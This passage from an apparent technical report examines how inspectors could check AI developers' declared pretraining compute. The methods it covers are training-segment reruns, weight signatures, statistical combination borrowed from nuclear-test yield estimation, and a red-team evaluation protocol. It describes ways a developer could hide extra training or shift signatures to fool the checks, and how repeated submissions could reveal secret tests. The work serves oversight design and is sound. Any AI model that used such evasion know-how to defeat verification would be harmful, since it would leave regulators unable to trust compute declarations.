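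The developer in the running example would have to hide 15 trillion extra tokens from these checks. If it spread them evenly through the run, every segment would contain twice the declared amount of data, and rerunning any segment should reveal the mismatch. If it put them all before the declared run, the starting weights would be wrong. The cheaper checks use about 1.3 percent of the original compute, or 57,000 H100-hours for the declared 15-trillion-token run. That comes to around $142,000, about 20 times the price of the 10-billion-token fine-tune.

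A light fine-tune is harder to catch in a transcript than a hidden half of pretraining. Choi and colleagues say that their checks can miss small changes to the weights and modest additions of data in a few segments, and do not cover reinforcement learning. Random sampling has a similar weakness. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, require the trainer to commit to its checkpoints, then rerun k randomly chosen segments. If a share s of the run is false, the chance of missing it is at most:

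(1 − s)^k

The inspector needs to check 29 segments to have a 95 percent chance of catching a run that is 10 percent false. In tests with 10 segments, 31 to 49 percent of such runs passed, compared with a predicted 35 percent, and none passed when half the run was false. The tests used models with at most 500,000 parameters and a single fixed method of cheating.

A 10-billion-token fine-tune is only 0.07 percent of a 15-trillion-token run, so 29 random segments would include part of it about 2 percent of the time. The inspector should therefore always rerun the last segments before the base checkpoint and as much of the later training as possible, and sample randomly only from the long middle of the run. The segments also have to join up, because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a trainer could otherwise commit to the segments of one run and submit the model from another. The inspector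 needs only hashes of the weights to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the final one ends at the submitted weights.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 1 in 100 submitted models is disguised, and a test flags 90 percent of disguised models and 5 percent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 9 of the 10 disguised models and about 50 of the 990 honest ones. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged models, or about 15 percent, would be disguised.

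| Share of models disguised | False-alarm rate (%) | Share of alarms that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 65 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 67 |

Nobody knows how many developers would disguise a model, so the inspector can't choose the right row of this table with any confidence. The inspector could in principle measure the false-alarm rate, but estimating a rate of 5 percent to within about 1 percentage point takes about 475 independent, undisguised models. Thakur and Khoury note that many fine-tunes of one base model count as a single model for this purpose. Only tens of models are near the European threshold, so the inspector would have to calibrate on much smaller ones and hope that the rate carries over.

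Honest developers will set off many of the alarms when they average checkpoints, train for low-bit hardware or change their recipes without documenting it. An alarm from any one of these tests is a good reason to ask for intermediate checkpoints and logs, or to rerun part of the training, but it is not enough evidence for a fine.

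## Combining the clues when the developer knows the tests

No single signature is reliable enough to settle a dispute over training compute, so an inspector will want to combine several into one estimate with a realistic margin of error. Seismologists had a similar problem during the Cold War, when they inferred the size of nuclear explosions from several kinds of seismic wave. Their methods carry over well to models that nobody has tampered with. But a developer who knows the inspector's method may be able to shift several signatures at once.

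### From signatures to one estimate

In *Multivariate Calibration and Yield Estimation*, Shumway (1992) treats each seismic reading as a straight-line function of the logarithm of an explosion's yield. An inspector can do the same for each signature y:

y = a + b × log₁₀ D + error

The inspector fits a and b using models of similar size with known training histories, then solves for the submitted model's log₁₀ D. The error in log₁₀ D is the scatter around the line divided by the slope b, so signatures that change little with D give poor estimates.

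Working in logarithms also keeps low estimates from getting too much weight. Lyons and Chapon (2017), in *Combining parameter values or p-values*, warn that this can happen when errors grow with the estimate, because an estimate that happens to be low also looks more precise. Suppose two signatures give 10 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, each with an error of 50 percent. Weighting them by their errors in tokens gives a combined estimate of 12 trillion. In logarithms the errors are equal, so the two get equal weight and the combined estimate is 20 trillion.

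Shumway tested the method on 16 explosions at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, using six for calibration and estimating the yields of the other ten. Multiplying and dividing each estimate by its uncertainty factor gives a 95 percent interval. With calibration data alone, the factors ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. One odd reading among the six raised the slope of one line to 0.98, compared with 0.83 for all 16 explosions. A version that used only plausible prior assumptions about the lines underestimated all ten yields, giving 98 kilotons for a 165-kiloton explosion. Combining the assumptions with the six calibration events worked better, with factors of 1.6 to 1.8.

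An inspector may have six or fewer well-documented models of the right size, and a single model with an unexplained loss spike could skew the calibration in the same way.

### Errors that signatures share

Suppose three signatures each give an estimate of log₁₀ D with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a factor of two. That is optimistic, since the fitted law for quantization damage was wrong by a factor of ten for one small model outside the family it was fitted to. For n estimates with the same standard deviation s and a correlation ρ between each pair:

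standard deviation of the mean = s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors are independent, the mean of the three has a standard deviation of 0.173. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.245, and adding more signatures with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.212.

In the running example, an honest model trained on 15 trillion tokens would give a combined estimate of 30 trillion or more about 11 percent of the time. An inspector who wrongly assumed independence would put that chance at 4 percent.

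Seismologists could sometimes justify treating the errors in different measurements as independent. At the US test site in Nevada, three wave measurements had uncertainty factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13, and their errors appeared to be unrelated. Combining them gave a factor of 1.33. Signatures of pretraining are less likely to be independent because they depend on the same training recipe. For example, learning-rate decay increases quantization damage and lowers loss, and both changes make a model look more heavily trained.

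Calibration can also introduce shared errors. In their study of embedding rows, Zhang and colleagues estimate token frequency from row lengths and from text counts. The calibration curve for row lengths uses frequencies from the text counts, which depend on an assumed mixture of training data. If that mixture is wrong, both estimates may be wrong, even though the study describes them as independent. The share of non-ASCII byte tokens varied with the assumed mixture, from 0.15 to 0.27 percent under five mixtures to 0.66 percent under a sixth with more text in rare scripts.

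When signatures differ in precision, the standard method chooses the weights that minimise the error of the combined estimate. With strong correlations, these weights can behave oddly. Take two estimates with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4:

| Correlation | Weight on the less precise estimate | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.179 |

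Assuming a very high correlation therefore isn't cautious. Valassi and Chierici (2013) show in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* that whenever a weight is negative, raising some of the correlations further makes the combined estimate look more precise. Negative weights would also let a developer lower the combined estimate by making the less precise signature indicate heavier training. The inspector should rule out negative weights and try a range of correlations.

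Some signatures, such as quantization damage at 3 bits and at 4 bits, are so similar that they should count as one. Lyons and Chapon advise choosing between them by expected sensitivity, before seeing the results. They also note that the calculated error does not depend on whether the estimates agree, so the inspector has to report any disagreement separately.

### Calibrating on other model families

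Checkpoints from a single training run share an architecture, dataset and optimizer, so 100 of them provide less calibration data than 100 independent models would. Suppose errors in estimates of log₁₀ D have a standard deviation of 0.25 between model families and a further 0.15 between checkpoints within a family. With 20 checkpoints from each of five families, the average calibration error has a standard deviation of 0.113. Treating the 100 checkpoints as independent would give 0.029, about a quarter of the correct value.

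The inspector should therefore leave out one whole family at a time, calibrate on the rest, and measure the error on the family left out. If the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.245 over six families tested this way, the uncertainty factor for a seventh is about 4.8. It would be 3.0 if the inspector knew the standard deviation exactly.

Calibrating on the wrong family has led to false accusations before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and US analysts had calibrated their yield formula largely on explosions in Nevada. The hot rock under Nevada weakens some seismic waves by a factor of about two compared with the rock under the Soviet sites, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributes incorrect claims that the Soviet Union had broken the limit to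 the failure to allow for such differences. The two countries ratified the treaty only in 1990, after each had measured an explosion at the other's test site.

An inspector could run a similar check using the small reference models suggested earlier for quantization damage. The developer would train these models under observation, and the inspector would then measure every signature on them.

### When someone has shifted one of the readings

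If a developer lowers only one of the three estimates by 0.6 (a factor of four), the mean falls by 0.2. It then understates the number of tokens by a factor of about 1.6, so the 30-trillion-token model looks like one trained on 19 trillion.

The inspector could use the median or the highest estimate instead. When the developer is honest, the highest of the three estimates is too high by a factor of 1.5 on average, so the inspector has to divide it by 1.5. The next table compares the three rules, assuming normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the share of honest developers' models that each rule flags if the inspector investigates any model whose estimate is more than twice the declared figure.

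| Rule | Typical understatement, one signature shifted | Two shifted | All three shifted | Honest models flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 | 11 |
| Median | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4 | 12 |
| Highest, divided by 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 13 |

The median works well if the developer can shift only one signature, but does worse than the mean if the developer can shift two. The highest estimate is the most robust because nearly every developer with something to hide wants its model to look less trained, and one unshifted signature is enough to prevent the model from looking that way. Without the correction, using the highest estimate would flag 32 percent of models from honest developers.

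One innocent error can dominate the highest estimate. If an unusual recipe makes the estimate from a single signature four times too high, the corrected highest estimate is 2.7 times too high on average, and the inspector would flag about two-thirds of honest developers' models that used that recipe. Using the mean, the inspector would flag about a third. The highest estimate is therefore sensible for deciding which models need a closer look, while the median is better for estimating how many tokens a model was trained on.

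A disagreement alarm measures the spread of the estimates instead of their level. Under the same assumptions, an alarm that sounds when the highest estimate is more than five times the lowest would go off for 5 percent of honest models and catch the fourfold shift in one signature about half the time. If the developer shifted all three signatures by the same amount, the alarm would sound no more often than for an honest model.

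### Why accuracy on honest models is not enough

All these error figures come from models whose developers were not trying to mislead anyone. A test can be very accurate on such models and still fail against someone who designs a model to pass it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) examined ten schemes for identifying models, which had mostly been tested against harmless changes. The schemes largely failed against opponents who knew how they worked, and the models remained useful.

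A 2026 estimator that infers training compute from the power use of two graphics chips shows the same effect on a measurement closer to the inspector's. Its median error was 10.4 percent on ordinary workloads and about 25 percent under the most effective evasion strategy, and in the worst case it understated the compute by 41 percent. Its error on ordinary workloads was therefore a poor guide to the worst case. These figures do not predict how well weight signatures would perform, because the signals are different.

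Security researchers therefore assume that the opponent knows the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also assumes that the opponent has ample computing power, because it tests whether a defence works at all rather than how much effort it takes to break. Combining several tests doesn't remove the need to assume that the opponent knows the system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies when stacking detectors is worthwhile, bases its measurements on an adversary that knows the defence it faces.

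However, an inspector has good reason to assume a limit on the compute a developer uses to disguise its model. A disguise that takes another 10 percent of the pretraining compute is no longer a light fine-tune, and it gives the developer another large run to hide.

### A fair evaluation

A fair evaluation would have separate teams play the inspector and the opponent:

1. The inspecting team fixes its calibration, combining rule and alarm thresholds, and publishes everything except any random choices it will make later.
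2. An independent group trains pairs of models like those proposed earlier for the cost curve, one with twice as many training tokens as the other, from several families that played no part in the calibration.
3. The opposing team receives the longer-trained models and tries to make them look like the shorter-trained ones. It works against the combined estimate and the disagreement alarm together, not one signature at a time.
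4. Its compute budget is 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent of pretraining, including failed attempts. It also has to keep a set share of the capability gained from the extra training, for example 80 percent.
5. The inspecting team receives disguised, undisguised and shorter-trained models in random order, all with ordinary post-training, and estimates the number of tokens for each.
6. The organisers publish the median and worst errors for each budget, how often the 95 percent intervals contained the true number, and how many honest models set off an alarm.

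Nobody has run such an evaluation for pretraining compute. Its main advantage over testing each signature separately would be to show whether shifting one signature makes another harder to shift.

The limited evidence suggests that the two signatures based on a model's predictions don't conflict much. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, quantization-aware training shifted both in the direction a developer would want, but the developer would have difficulty matching the amounts. The loss rose about 30 times as much as the running example requires. Judged by its loss, a model altered that much would look far less trained than the developer had declared, which might well set off the disagreement alarm.

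Signatures based on the size of the weights are harder to change without detection. Closing the 18 percent gap in norm calculated earlier for a cosine schedule requires a relative displacement of at least 0.22, which is more than in almost any ordinary instruct model and far more than changing the quantization damage may require. An inspector with a trustworthy base checkpoint could easily see such a displacement. Without that checkpoint, the developer could hide the change much more easily, because the overall size of some matrices has no effect on what the model can do.

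### What randomly chosen tests add

As suggested earlier, evaluators could wait to choose quantizers and text until the developer has submitted the weights. The best evidence that this makes evasion harder comes from *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its test identifies a model's ancestor from how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer as it reads a set of texts. A simulated opponent knew the whole method but not the 200 texts the owner would use.

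The similarity between the altered model and its ancestor fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the opponent's own texts, but it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the owner's private texts. Stronger attempts lowered it only slightly more and increasingly damaged the model's performance.

The experiment covered two models. The opponent prepared with 200 texts from one dataset, while the private texts came from another. A more determined opponent would prepare with many kinds of text, so the gap could be smaller in practice. Tang and colleagues say that stronger attacks need further study. Their test also identifies a model's ancestry, which ordinary training hardly changes, whereas signatures of pretraining compute can shift even by accident.

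The benefit of choosing tests at random depends on what share of the possible tests a disguise can pass. If that share is q, the disguise passes k independently chosen tests with probability q^k. A disguise that works on half of the possible tests has a 3 percent chance of passing five, while one that works on 90 percent has a 59 percent chance. Random choice should therefore work well against a model adapted to one rounding grid, but not against a flatter loss minimum or a general rise in loss.

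Even if the tests start out secret, a developer that can submit a model repeatedly and see its results will gradually learn which tests it faces. The inspector should limit the number of submissions, report only the overall outcome, and keep some tests in reserve.

### What decision the estimate can support

Suppose a developer declares a total of 15 trillion training tokens, and the combined estimate is 30 trillion. With a standard deviation of 0.245, this estimate is only 2.1 times as likely if the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens as it is if the declaration is true. Since most developers are presumably honest, the declaration may still be more likely true than false.

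The estimate would have to exceed 45 trillion tokens for a 95 percent interval to exclude the declared figure, or 72 trillion if the inspector had only six families for calibration. The estimate for an undisguised 30-trillion-token model would exceed the lower threshold 23 percent of the time and the higher one 6 percent of the time. An inspector who required this standard would therefore miss most twofold understatements, even if nobody tried to hide them.

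Similar results in several of a developer's models are weaker evidence than they seem. Five independent results like the one above would together be about 40 times as likely if the declarations were false as if they were true. But models from one developer usually share a recipe, so the same calibration error could explain all five.

The estimate is much better suited to deciding which developers should provide more evidence. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in roughly increasing order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the developer's computing clusters, and partial penalties. An estimate of twice the declared figure would justify a request for clarification, including training logs and intermediate checkpoints. If the answers don't explain the result, a focused investigation could include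 rerunning parts of the declared training. Baker and colleagues add that the burden of such investigations gives developers a reason to keep careful records.

A finding of violation should rest on those records and reruns. The weights alone might be enough in extreme cases, for example if a developer declared 500 billion tokens and every signature indicated tens of trillions. Even then, the inspector would first need to calibrate the signatures on models trained with a similar recipe, or risk repeating the mistake made over the Soviet tests.

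A low compute estimate should not exempt a model from inspection, because the kind of developer Shavit describes would submit weights only after checking that they passed the tests. The inspector should therefore also demand full records for some models chosen at random, regardless of their estimates.
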